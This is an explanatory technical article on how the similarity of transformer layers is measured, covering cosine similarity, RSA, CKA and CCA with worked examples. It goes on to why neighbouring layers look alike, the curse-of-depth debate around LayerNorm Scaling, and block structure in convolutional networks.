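# Layer-by-Layer Similarity in Pretrained and Fine-Tuned Transformers

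## How the similarity of two layers is measured

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers, all of the same design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers and outputs an altered set. Researchers can record these numbers at every depth and compare them to try to find where in the stack the computation changes and where it seems to stay the same. When a layer's output is almost identical to its input, an engineer may hope to delete the layer and get a faster model that works as well. Whether the two count as almost identical depends on the measure of similarity. Several measures are in common use, and they can give opposite results for the same pair of layers.

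### Layers, hidden states and training

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector changes on its way up the stack. Its value at a given depth is the token's hidden state at that depth, and the single numbers in it are its coordinates (much of the literature says neurons or channels). Each layer has two parts: an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on every token separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, so that for the layer as a whole

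h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h(l) is the hidden state after l layers and f is the combined update from the two sublayers. Through attention, f also depends on the other tokens in the input. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream, and the path that carries h(l) past the sublayers unaltered is a residual connection or skip connection. In BERT a normalisation step rescales the sum after every addition, so the equation is exact only for models that normalise before each sublayer instead, as GPT-2 and the standard vision transformer do. The count starts at h(0), the vector before any layer has acted on it, which is why a model with 12 layers has 13 hidden states per token.

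BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can draw information from the whole text, before and after it. It learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another by training on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*). BERT also places a special CLS token in front of the text, and for classification tasks the final hidden state of that token goes to the classifier. The GPT models are decoders, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. They learn to predict the next token from the final hidden state of the last one. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, usually with a CLS token added. Otherwise, it works almost exactly like a transformer for text (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues,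 2021, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*).

Transformers are usually pretrained at length on a very large general dataset, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on tasks including MNLI, a set of over 433,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. They attached a new output layer to the CLS token and trained it together with the rest of BERT. Fine-tuning can change the weights of every layer, and the measures that compare two layers of one model can also compare a layer before fine-tuning with the same layer after it.

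### Cosine similarity

The simplest measure takes one token, looks up its hidden states h and h′ at two depths, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, h′) = ⟨h, h′⟩ / (‖h‖ · ‖h′‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two hidden-state vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Averaging over many tokens gives one score for the pair of layers. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the result, so a layer that only doubled every hidden state would score 1.

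The result still depends on the choice of coordinates. The formula pairs coordinate 5 at one depth with coordinate 5 at the other, which makes sense only if the two are related. In two networks that started from different random weights, they generally aren't, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. They are more likely to be related within one transformer, where every layer adds to the same residual stream and a coordinate may keep its meaning from bottom to top.

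In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) checked this on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer whose hidden states have 384 coordinates. They trained it from scratch on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and compared each layer with the last one using both cosine and a measure that stays the same when all of a layer's hidden states are rotated together. The two curves followed the same trend. From this they infer that successive layers rotate the hidden states little or not at all, which they attribute to the residual connections. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence comes from one small model. According to a footnote, they also subtract each layer's average hidden state over all samples before taking the cosine. This matters when comparing results, because the raw cosine can be very different. Cosine is also a common score for choosing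 which layers to delete.

### Comparing tables of similarities: RSA and CKA

The other approach compares layers without matching their coordinates. It takes a set of inputs, computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer, and then compares the two resulting tables. Two layers count as similar if the same inputs are alike in both.

The method comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) for relating computer models to measurements of brain activity, where nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or point in a brain scan. A later article, *Representational geometry*, calls the move from activity patterns to tables the "representational dissimilarity trick". The tables can be compared without a unit-by-unit mapping, which may take a separate experiment to establish.

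Representational similarity analysis (RSA) goes as follows in the version that Merchant and colleagues applied to BERT. They ran text through two models, say BERT before and after fine-tuning, and picked 5,000 tokens at random. For one layer of the first model they computed the cosine similarity of every token with every other, which fills a table of 5,000 by 5,000, and they did the same for the corresponding layer of the second model. Such a table is symmetric and has 1s along its diagonal, so all the information sits in the upper triangle, about 12.5 million pairs. The final score is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two triangles:

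RSA(X, Y) = corr(upper triangle of S_X, upper triangle of S_Y)

where S_X and S_Y are the tables. It can range from −1 to 1. Merchant and colleagues warn that RSA can pick up differences with no bearing on the model's behaviour, and to guard against this they repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) differs in what goes into the tables. Write the hidden states of n inputs at one depth as a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and those at the other depth as Y. The widths need not match. The steps are:

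1. Subtract from each column its average, so that every coordinate averages zero over the inputs.
2. Form the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between pairs of inputs.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the size of each table, so that the overall scale drops out.

The sum in step 3 equals ‖YᵀX‖², which is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than coordinates, and the whole measure becomes

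CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives the handiest interpretation: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It is cosine similarity again, applied to tables of relations instead of to hidden states.

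In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) took the formula from earlier work on kernel methods and proposed using it to compare the layers of neural networks. The version above, with plain dot products, is linear CKA. They also tried a kernel that lets the user emphasise small distances over large ones, found similar results in most experiments, and made the linear version their default.

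CKA does not change if all the hidden states of a layer are rotated or reflected, have their coordinates reordered, are multiplied by the same constant, or have the same vector added to them, but stretching a single coordinate does change it. RSA with cosines in its tables behaves mostly the same way, except that adding a vector affects it by changing the angles between hidden states. The two measures are closely related, and *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result that linear CKA equals a whitened form of RSA under certain conditions. In practice, a few inputs with very large activations can determine the CKA score, because CKA uses dot products, which grow with the length of the vectors, whereas cosines weight every input equally.

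### The CCA family, and how well the measures work

Before CKA, the usual tool was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of the resulting correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂, ..., is the similarity score. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first discards the directions in which each layer varies least, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's accuracy had settled, and interpreted the corresponding directions as noise. Their method, PWCCA, uses a weighted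 mean instead, Σ αᵢρᵢ, with larger weights αᵢ for directions that account for more of one layer's activity. Because the weights come from only that layer, swapping the layers can change the score.

Plain CCA ignores more differences between layers than CKA does, because its result stays the same under any invertible linear map, including stretching. One argument for this is that the next layer's weights could undo any such map. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives all layers the same score when the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, since a linear map can then carry any arrangement of independent points onto any other. For DeiT-S, that would apply to any comparison on fewer than 384 images.

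They also ran a test that any similarity measure should pass. They trained 10 small convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they then used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. The match was correct in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA, compared with 11.1% with PWCCA and at most 15.1% with SVCCA.

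CKA owes much of its popularity to those numbers, but they do not carry over to transformers. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on 10 transformer encoders for English-to-German translation, with 12 sublayers each and 75,804 tokens of input. When they recorded the hidden state after the residual addition, linear CKA identified the right sublayer 73.6% of the time, against 95.2% for a version of CCA that averages squared correlations. When they recorded it just after the scaling step of the normalisation, linear CKA reached 95.6% and the same CCA score 87.8%. The choice between CKA and CCA is therefore much less clear for transformers than the main result suggests, and where in the layer the hidden state is recorded matters at least as much.

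### Two worked examples

Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that four inputs have the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in layer A. Layer B rotates them by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The cosine between the two layers is 0 for every input; for the first, it is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. To compute CKA, let the rows of X be the states in layer A and the rows of Y those in layer B. CKA requires columns that average zero, and these already do. YᵀX has the entries 0, −2, 2 and 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 8. XᵀX and YᵀY each have two 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a norm of √8. CKA is therefore 8 / (√8 · √8) = 1, its maximum, because the rotation doesn't change how similar the inputs are to one another.

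Adding a third coordinate that equals 10 for every input changes layer A's vectors to (1, 0, 10), (−1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10). Layer B's become (1, 0, 10) for the first two inputs and (−1, 0, 10) for the last two. All the vectors have length √101, so the cosines between the two layers' vectors for the four inputs are 101/101, 99/101, 100/101 and 100/101, with a mean of about 0.99. But CKA is 0, because centring removes the constant third coordinate and every entry of YᵀX is then zero.

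| Measure | Cross turned by 90 degrees | Large constant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, raw | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mean cosine, after centring | 0 | 0 |
| RSA, with cosines in the tables | 1 | −1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0 |

RSA is −1 in the right-hand column because the pairs of inputs that are least alike in layer A are the most alike in layer B. CKA is 0 because its tables include each input's product with itself, and here those positive terms cancel the negative ones.

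The second example resembles a real case. Trained transformers often have an outlier channel, one coordinate with values far larger than the rest, and it can keep the raw cosine near 1 regardless of the values of the other coordinates.

Both examples matter for deciding whether a layer can be removed. In the example with the large constant coordinate, layer B gives inputs 1 and 2 identical hidden states, so no later computation on those states can distinguish the two inputs, even though the cosine is 0.99. In the rotated cross example, layer B preserves every distinction, but an output head that separates inputs 1 and 2 by the sign of their first coordinate would fail until it was retrained, because that coordinate is 0 for both. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the output head will work directly on a lower layer's hidden state.

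A layer can therefore be redundant in two senses. It is geometrically redundant if its output is nearly the same vector as its input, and functionally redundant if removing it leaves the model's performance on a stated task nearly unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of measures of both internal states and outputs, and concludes that the two kinds of measure generally can't be expected to correlate. The only fairly safe inference is that if two models' outputs differ a lot, their hidden states also differ somewhere, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference.

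### Reading a similarity map

Papers usually present their results as a similarity map, a heatmap with a model's layers along both axes. The colour of each cell shows how similar two layers are. Cells on the diagonal compare each layer with itself, so their value is 1. The cells next to the diagonal compare neighbouring layers, and the corners farthest from it compare the first and last layers. If the bright colour fades steadily with distance from the diagonal, the hidden states change gradually. A bright square on the diagonal indicates block structure, a run of consecutive layers that are highly similar to each other and less similar to the layers outside the run. A dark row and column crossing at one layer mark a layer unlike all the others. It helps to check the colour scale first, because a scale that starts at 0.8 can make a similarity of 0.85 look like a sharp break.

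A map can also compare two models, one on each axis, such as BERT before and after fine-tuning. The diagonal then need not be 1, and it shows how much fine-tuning has changed each layer.

Some patterns in a similarity map come from where the activations were recorded, not from what the model learned. Kornblith and colleagues recorded their translation encoders after each sublayer but before the residual addition, and got a checkerboard in which attention outputs resembled each other and feed-forward outputs resembled each other. A residual network for images produced a similar grid until they plotted the states after the addition separately from those inside the residual branches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues included normalisation layers and the inner activations of the feed-forward sublayers in their maps of vision transformers, which also show a grid. A map with one hidden state per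 layer, taken after the addition, does not show these alternations.

The result also depends on which tokens are compared. The obvious choice is CLS for a BERT classifier, because the output depends on it, and the last token for a decoder. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) uses only CLS for RSA at all 13 depths. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) uses one vector per word, taken from the last piece when the model splits a word. An average over all tokens mostly reflects the ordinary tokens, which may not behave like CLS. In the vision transformer that Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues examined, the lower half of the network mostly passes CLS along through the skip connections and makes larger updates to the image patches, while the upper half does the reverse. A similarity map made from CLS would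 therefore probably show little change between layers in the lower half, and one made from image patches would show little change in the upper half.

The choice of input text can also change the result, though it does not always. Wu and colleagues used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated collection of English text, and found consistent results on a second dataset. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's hidden states greatly for text like the fine-tuning data but only slightly for other kinds of text. A similarity measurement therefore describes the effect of fine-tuning on the kind of text tested.

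Kornblith and colleagues also give an early example of a bright region that did indicate idle layers. They built convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 in which they repeated the layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy was 93.9% for the original network, 94.8% at double depth, 93.7% at four times and 91.3% at eight times. In the map of the deepest network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer, accuracy levelled off less than halfway up, so the layers above that point did not improve the result. These networks had no residual connections, and the residual networks they tested did not have this problem. Transformers do have residual connections. Each layer adds to a copy of its input, so some similarity between neighbouring layers is built in.

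## Why neighbouring layers look alike

Neighbouring layers resembled each other in every pretrained language model that Wu and colleagues compared. The models had between 3 and 24 layers. They included BERT, GPT, GPT-2, XLNet (a transformer that learned to predict the words of a text in shuffled order) and three versions of ELMo, an older model that exists both as a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time, and as a transformer. In Wu and colleagues' map of linear CKA scores, the diagonal and the cells just beside it were very bright.

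Similar diagonals appeared between different models. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24, and a layer in one was most similar to the layer at the same relative depth in the other, so layer 6 of BERT-base would match layer 12 of BERT-large. The residual stream can't explain this directly, because two models don't share one. XLNet was an exception, as its lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues suspect this is due to its unusual training objective.

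They also matched each coordinate in one layer with the coordinate in the other layer that correlated with it most, then averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of the same model and low between layers of different models. A residual stream would produce this result, because each layer adds to a coordinate's existing value and part of that value carries over. Attention weights, which layers don't pass on through the stream, showed the pattern of similar neighbouring layers only in some cases.

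### Untrained models show it too

Models of the same family usually learn from the same data, which could by itself make them similar. To check this, Wu and colleagues added untrained models with random weights. The layers within each of these models were again highly similar to one another, and two random GPT-2 models were more alike than a random GPT-2 and a random XLNet.

Some of the similarity within a model therefore comes from its architecture alone, but the control doesn't measure how much of it does in a trained model. Training does change the hidden states, because random and pretrained models mostly had low similarity to each other, except that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of random ones. Wu and colleagues think that random models may carry the input upwards without processing it much. They also mention a reviewer's alternative explanation, that the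 lower layers of a trained model stay closer to their random starting point.

The control also doesn't prove that the residual connection is responsible. Multiplying all hidden states by a wide random matrix roughly preserves the angles between them, and CKA compares only how the hidden states of different inputs relate to each other. An untrained network could therefore score highly on CKA across several layers even without residual connections. Cosine similarity is a better test here, because a random matrix would turn each hidden state in a new direction, and its cosine with the original would be close to 0.

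### What repeated addition does to the cosine

The effect of the residual connection on the cosine is easy to calculate in a simplified model. Suppose that the initial hidden state has length 1, and that every layer adds an update of length 0.2 that is perpendicular to the initial state and to all the other updates. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length after l layers is

‖h(l)‖² = 1 + 0.04·l

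For a later layer m, the dot product of h(l) and h(m) is just ‖h(l)‖², because everything added in between is perpendicular to h(l). Dividing by the two lengths gives

cos(h(l), h(m)) = ‖h(l)‖ / ‖h(m)‖ = √((1 + 0.04·l) / (1 + 0.04·m))

The first two states, h(0) and h(1), have a cosine similarity of 1/√1.04, or 0.981. For h(0) and h(25), it is 1/√2, or 0.707. A similarity map of this model would be brightest along the diagonal and fade with distance from it, even though no two layers do the same thing.

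The cosine between the twenty-fifth and twenty-sixth states is √(1.96/2), or 0.990. The first and twenty-fifth layers each add an update of length 0.2. The cosine is higher for the later pair only because the state has grown from length 1 to length 1.4, and the same update turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. A similarity map that gets brighter towards the top layers therefore does not prove that those layers compute less.

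Neighbouring layers can also have a high cosine when the update between them is large. If the update is perpendicular to the state and half as long, the cosine between the states before and after it is still 0.894.

The increase in similarity with depth depends on the assumption that all updates have the same length. If each update is instead 20% as long as the current state, the state grows exponentially and every pair of neighbouring layers has the same cosine similarity. If the updates shrink with the square root of depth, the upper layers look even more alike than they do with equal-length updates.

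| Length of the update in layer l | 1st and 2nd state | 25th and 26th state | 1st and 26th state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| 20% of the current state | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.612 |
| 0.2/√l | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.931 |

### Where real models differ

Perpendicular updates are a reasonable assumption for an untrained model, because random directions in a space with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular. In the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. Updates from trained layers need not be perpendicular to the state. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theory of how signals grow or shrink as they pass through a transformer, derives its formulas by assuming that a sublayer's output is uncorrelated with its input, but notes that the two do correlate in practice. *Do Language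 Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the cosine between the updates and the state in Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, and finds that it changes abruptly around the middle of the network, so it can't be zero throughout.

An update that points partly along the state lengthens it and turns it less than a perpendicular update would, while one that points partly against the state cancels some of it and turns it more. For an update half as long as the state, the cosine between neighbouring states is 0.945 if the update is at 60 degrees to the state, 0.894 at 90 degrees and 0.866 at 120 degrees.

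The updates don't have a constant length either. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) makes nearly the same calculation as the one above, with independent updates of length 1. After L layers the state has a typical length of √L, so the next layer would need an output about that long to overwrite it. Higher layers in trained models do produce larger outputs, which the paper attributes to learned scaling factors in the normalisation steps. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the updates become much shorter relative to the state near the middle of the network and stay short until the last few layers. The upper half of that model, apart from those last layers, therefore changes the direction of its hidden states less.

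Outlier channels break the simplified model too, because a single coordinate can then supply most of the state's length.

### Similarity as something to train for

Jiang and colleagues derive the same fading pattern from a different assumption. Earlier theoretical work on residual networks suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes hidden states take the shortest path from the first layer to the last. They assume that this holds exactly for a transformer at the end of training, so that each hidden state moves in a straight line. They prove that the cosine between a given layer and a lower one then rises steadily as the lower layer gets closer to it. On a straight line, all the updates point the same way, whereas in the calculation above they are all perpendicular. Both assumptions produce a map that fades away from the diagonal, so we can't tell from the map which is closer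 to the truth.

Their experiments do show that training affects how fast the similarity fades. In the small vision transformer DeiT-S, trained on the 10 image classes of CIFAR-10, the lower layers changed the hidden states a lot and the upper layers formed a plateau of high similarity. The same architecture trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet had no plateau; similarity dropped quickly with distance between layers at every depth, and states from distant layers were almost perpendicular after centring.

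Jiang and colleagues tested the role of residual connections by training plain 9-layer feed-forward networks, with and without them, to recognise handwritten digits. Cosine similarity, CKA and the accuracy of the output head at each depth followed the same trend in the networks with residual connections, but CKA no longer matched the other two measures in the networks without them. The researchers attribute this mismatch to rotations between layers, which CKA ignores. The result supports the idea that residual connections keep the layers' coordinates aligned, although these networks were much simpler than transformers.

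Aligned coordinates make early exits possible. A model exits early when it applies its output head to an intermediate hidden state and, if the prediction is confident enough, skips the remaining layers. In ordinary models the lower layers are poor at this. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose aligned training, in which every layer's hidden state goes through the same output head and the training loss is a weighted sum over all layers:

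loss = Σ λ(l) · loss(l), with λ(l) = 2l / (L(L + 1))

In a 12-layer model, the weights rise from about 0.013 for the first layer to 0.154 for the last. The method increased both the lower layers' cosine similarity to the last layer and their accuracy. Rewarding high cosine similarity directly in the loss increased neither by much.

On ImageNet, the standard DeiT-S reached 80.28% accuracy, and most images went through all its layers. With aligned training and early exits, the model ran 1.36 times as fast and reached 77.96%. A design with a separate output head for each layer was slightly more accurate, at 78.32%, and slightly faster, at 1.42 times the standard speed, but it has 26.27 million parameters instead of 22.05 million. The extra similarity made intermediate states more usable, but accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower than when the standard model ran in full.

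The CIFAR-10 results show that layers in a similarity plateau may still be needed. When Jiang and colleagues applied the output head at each depth of a standard 12-layer model, training accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, even though they suggest that the standard model's similar upper layers could be removed without much loss. After aligned training, accuracy levelled off at about layer 7. Whether the upper layers were dispensable depended on how the model had learned to use its output head, which the similarity map did not show.

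### The curse of depth

Many large language models have especially similar layers near the top. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this is a defect caused by where these models apply normalisation. They measured the angle between layers' hidden states on 256,000 tokens of web text and divided it by 180 degrees, giving a distance of 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite directions. In DeepSeek-7B, the distance fell below 0.2 after layer 18. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were within 0.2 of the layer before, and in the last third of LLaMA2-13B the distances approached zero. A distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, or a cosine of 0.81, so only the LLaMA2 layers come close to leaving the direction unchanged.

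All three models use pre-normalisation (Pre-LN), in which each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original. BERT-Large normalises after the addition (Post-LN), and its most similar layers were at the bottom instead of the top. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. These models provide the best evidence that the position of the normalisation matters, because the Post-LN model again had its similar layers at the bottom and the Pre-LN model had them at the top.

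Their explanation starts with the growth of the residual stream, which they measure as the variance σ² of the hidden state's coordinates. In a Pre-LN model nothing rescales the stream between layers, so the variance accumulates. The normalisation step divides the sublayer's input by σ. A small change in a large hidden state therefore makes little difference to what the sublayer receives, and little difference to its output. To express this, Sun and colleagues use the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. For a Pre-LN sublayer it is

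J = I + (response of the sublayer)

where I is the identity matrix and comes from the residual connection. The second term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ. As the stream grows, J approaches I, and the layer passes changes in its input straight through. Sun and colleagues show this for LLaMA2-7B, where the entries off the diagonal of the Jacobian nearly vanish in the deeper layers.

A layer whose Jacobian equals the identity can still change its input. For example, a layer that adds the same long vector to every hidden state has this Jacobian, but its output can point in quite a different direction from its input. It still can't treat different inputs differently, which is the main criticism of such layers.

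The theory is weaker on how fast the stream grows. Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that the variance grows exponentially with depth, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential growth. With the constants set to 1, as in their proof, each layer raises the variance from σ² to σ² + σ, so σ rises by just under half a unit per layer and the variance grows roughly with the square of depth. The deeper Jacobians would still approach the identity, but more slowly. The derivation also assumes random, independent weights of the same scale in every layer, although trained layers can learn larger outputs. In the 130-million-parameter model, most of the growth appeared only after about 2,000 training steps, so the growth is partly learned.

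### The proposed fix and its effect

The remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalisation step in layer l by 1/√l and adds no parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the final layer reached about 175 with ordinary Pre-LN and stayed around 25 with the scaling. Sun and colleagues then compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. For the two smaller models, the comparison includes scaled initialisation, an older method that shrinks some of the weights before training.

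| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | Scaled initialisation | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | n/a | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | n/a | 15.71 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the final loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. These are large improvements for such a small change, but they don't establish that lower variance is the cause. With scaled initialisation, the final-layer variance grew about as large as in ordinary Pre-LN, yet it still achieved 71% of the improvement at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million. In a vision transformer, applying the scaling right after the normalisation, as in the language models, lowered accuracy from 67.91% to 66.43%, while applying it after the sublayers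 instead raised accuracy to 68.75%.

It is also unclear why the fix should make neighbouring layers less alike, since smaller inputs lead to smaller updates unless the weights compensate. In the simplified model, updates that shrink with 1/√l raise the cosine between the 25th and 26th states from 0.990 to 0.999. Sun and colleagues report the opposite after training, with distances above 0.6 between most adjacent layers. By their formula, these distances correspond to angles of more than 108 degrees, so each update would have to be longer than the state and point against it. They may have rescaled the values for plotting, as was done for a similar plot, according to its caption. The result would then show that the distances rose, but not by how much.

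### Later tests

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, tested the effect of depth more directly. Two of them had also worked on the original paper. They trained Pre-LN models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise the same design, and picked the best learning rate for each. In the deeper models the variance was higher and the Jacobians were closer to the identity. They then replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best imitated it, and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The useful share fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. (Their table instead counts 12 of 12 layers and 18 of 32 as effective, which is a steeper fall, from 1.00 to 0.56.)

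The 32-layer model was nevertheless the best of the four, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72 for the 12-layer one. By the table's count, the 20 extra layers added 6 effective ones. The test also measures only whether a layer does something nonlinear, so a layer that rotated every hidden state by 90 degrees would fail it, even though its output would look nothing like its input.

Muhtar and colleagues found that several common design choices reduce the variance and are associated with better use of depth. These include stronger weight decay, longer input texts and layers that activate only some of their weights for each token. Other researchers have proposed new ways to normalise. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes a replacement for Pre-LN and proves that, given suitable settings, its output variance is lower than with LayerNorm Scaling.

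Lower variance has not reliably made very deep models better, though. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 and got worse only at 512. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down with depth when each method used its own best learning rate. These results cast some doubt on LayerNorm Scaling, which is meant to make deep layers useful, but they come from a paper that proposes a competing method.

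The most direct challenge comes from Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, far more than Sun and colleagues had used. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the smaller model's loss from 2.18 to 2.16 but did not improve the larger model's, which was 1.97 with the scaling and 1.96 without it. With the scaling, the larger model did better on synthetic reasoning tasks but worse on mathematical word problems. Kapl and colleagues also used each layer's influence on later tokens to estimate how far up the stack computation takes place. Contrary to the method's purpose, computation took place lower down with the scaling than in the ordinary model, and predictions from intermediate layers reached their best accuracy earlier.

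Another way to obtain deeper computation is to start with a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers during training. In one experiment, 1.7-billion-parameter models grown this way had practically the same final loss as the ordinary model. On a task that requires keeping track of variables, however, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also solved more mathematical word problems, 16.1% and 18.6% for two versions of the method, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. All these models use Pre-LN, so the position of the normalisation can't be the only reason why the upper layers of the ordinary model add so little.

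## Blocks of similar layers and what produces them

In a similarity map with block structure, layers ten or twenty steps apart in the same block can be almost as similar as neighbours, and similarity drops sharply at the block's edges. Small updates to a residual stream produce a different map, in which similarity fades steadily away from the diagonal. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) named block structure in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* They found it in convolutional image classifiers. The best evidence about its causes still comes from such networks, and only some of that evidence carries over to transformers.

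### Blocks in convolutional networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks (ResNets) on the CIFAR-10 images, with depths of up to 164 layers and up to 10 times the standard width, and mapped the linear CKA scores for each. The small networks had no block, but deeper or wider ones did, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. These networks worked well, with accuracy rising from 93.5% at a depth of 32 to 94.4% at 164. Wide networks developed a block even without residual connections, so the residual stream can't fully explain the blocks.

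Whether blocks appeared depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. When the researchers kept the architecture the same and used fewer training images, narrower and shallower networks also developed blocks.

Every training run of a large network produced a block. Its size and position varied between runs, and the hidden states inside it varied much more. Layers outside the block resembled the corresponding layers of networks with different random starting weights, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar across networks. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite trend, that networks from different random starts became more alike as they got wider.

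Two further experiments suggested that the layers in a block were redundant. Nguyen and colleagues first trained a linear probe on every layer, a simple classifier that predicts the image's class from that layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose from layer to layer in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. They then deleted residual units (small groups of layers that share one skip connection) one by one from the end of each stage. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but a larger effect in networks without one.

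The layers in the block still did more than copy their input. Each applied a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero, and the share of zeros was about the same inside and outside the block.

### How one component can decide a CKA score

A different way of writing linear CKA explains how a block can arise. Principal component analysis describes a layer's centred hidden states with a new set of directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the inputs differ most, the second is the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th direction in layer X, and let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for layer Y. Then

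CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are uncorrelated. The score weights each term by the product of the two components' variances, so a component with a large share of the variance has an even larger influence on the score.

Suppose two layers share a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance in each, and the other 10% in each layer is spread evenly over ten components unrelated to those of the other layer. The numerator of CKA is 0.9² = 0.81, because the unrelated components add nothing. Each square root in the denominator is √(0.9² + 10 · 0.01²) = √0.811, so their product is 0.811. CKA is therefore 0.81/0.811, or about 0.999, but it would be 0 without the shared component.

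The same formula explains the sharp edges. If only one of the two layers has the large component and the ten other components are identical in both, CKA is 0.035, even though the layers differ in only one direction.

| Share of variance in the large component | Both layers have it and share nothing else | Only one layer has it and they share everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.035 |
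| 50% | 0.909 | 0.302 |
| 30% | 0.647 | 0.594 |
| 10% | 0.110 | 0.943 |

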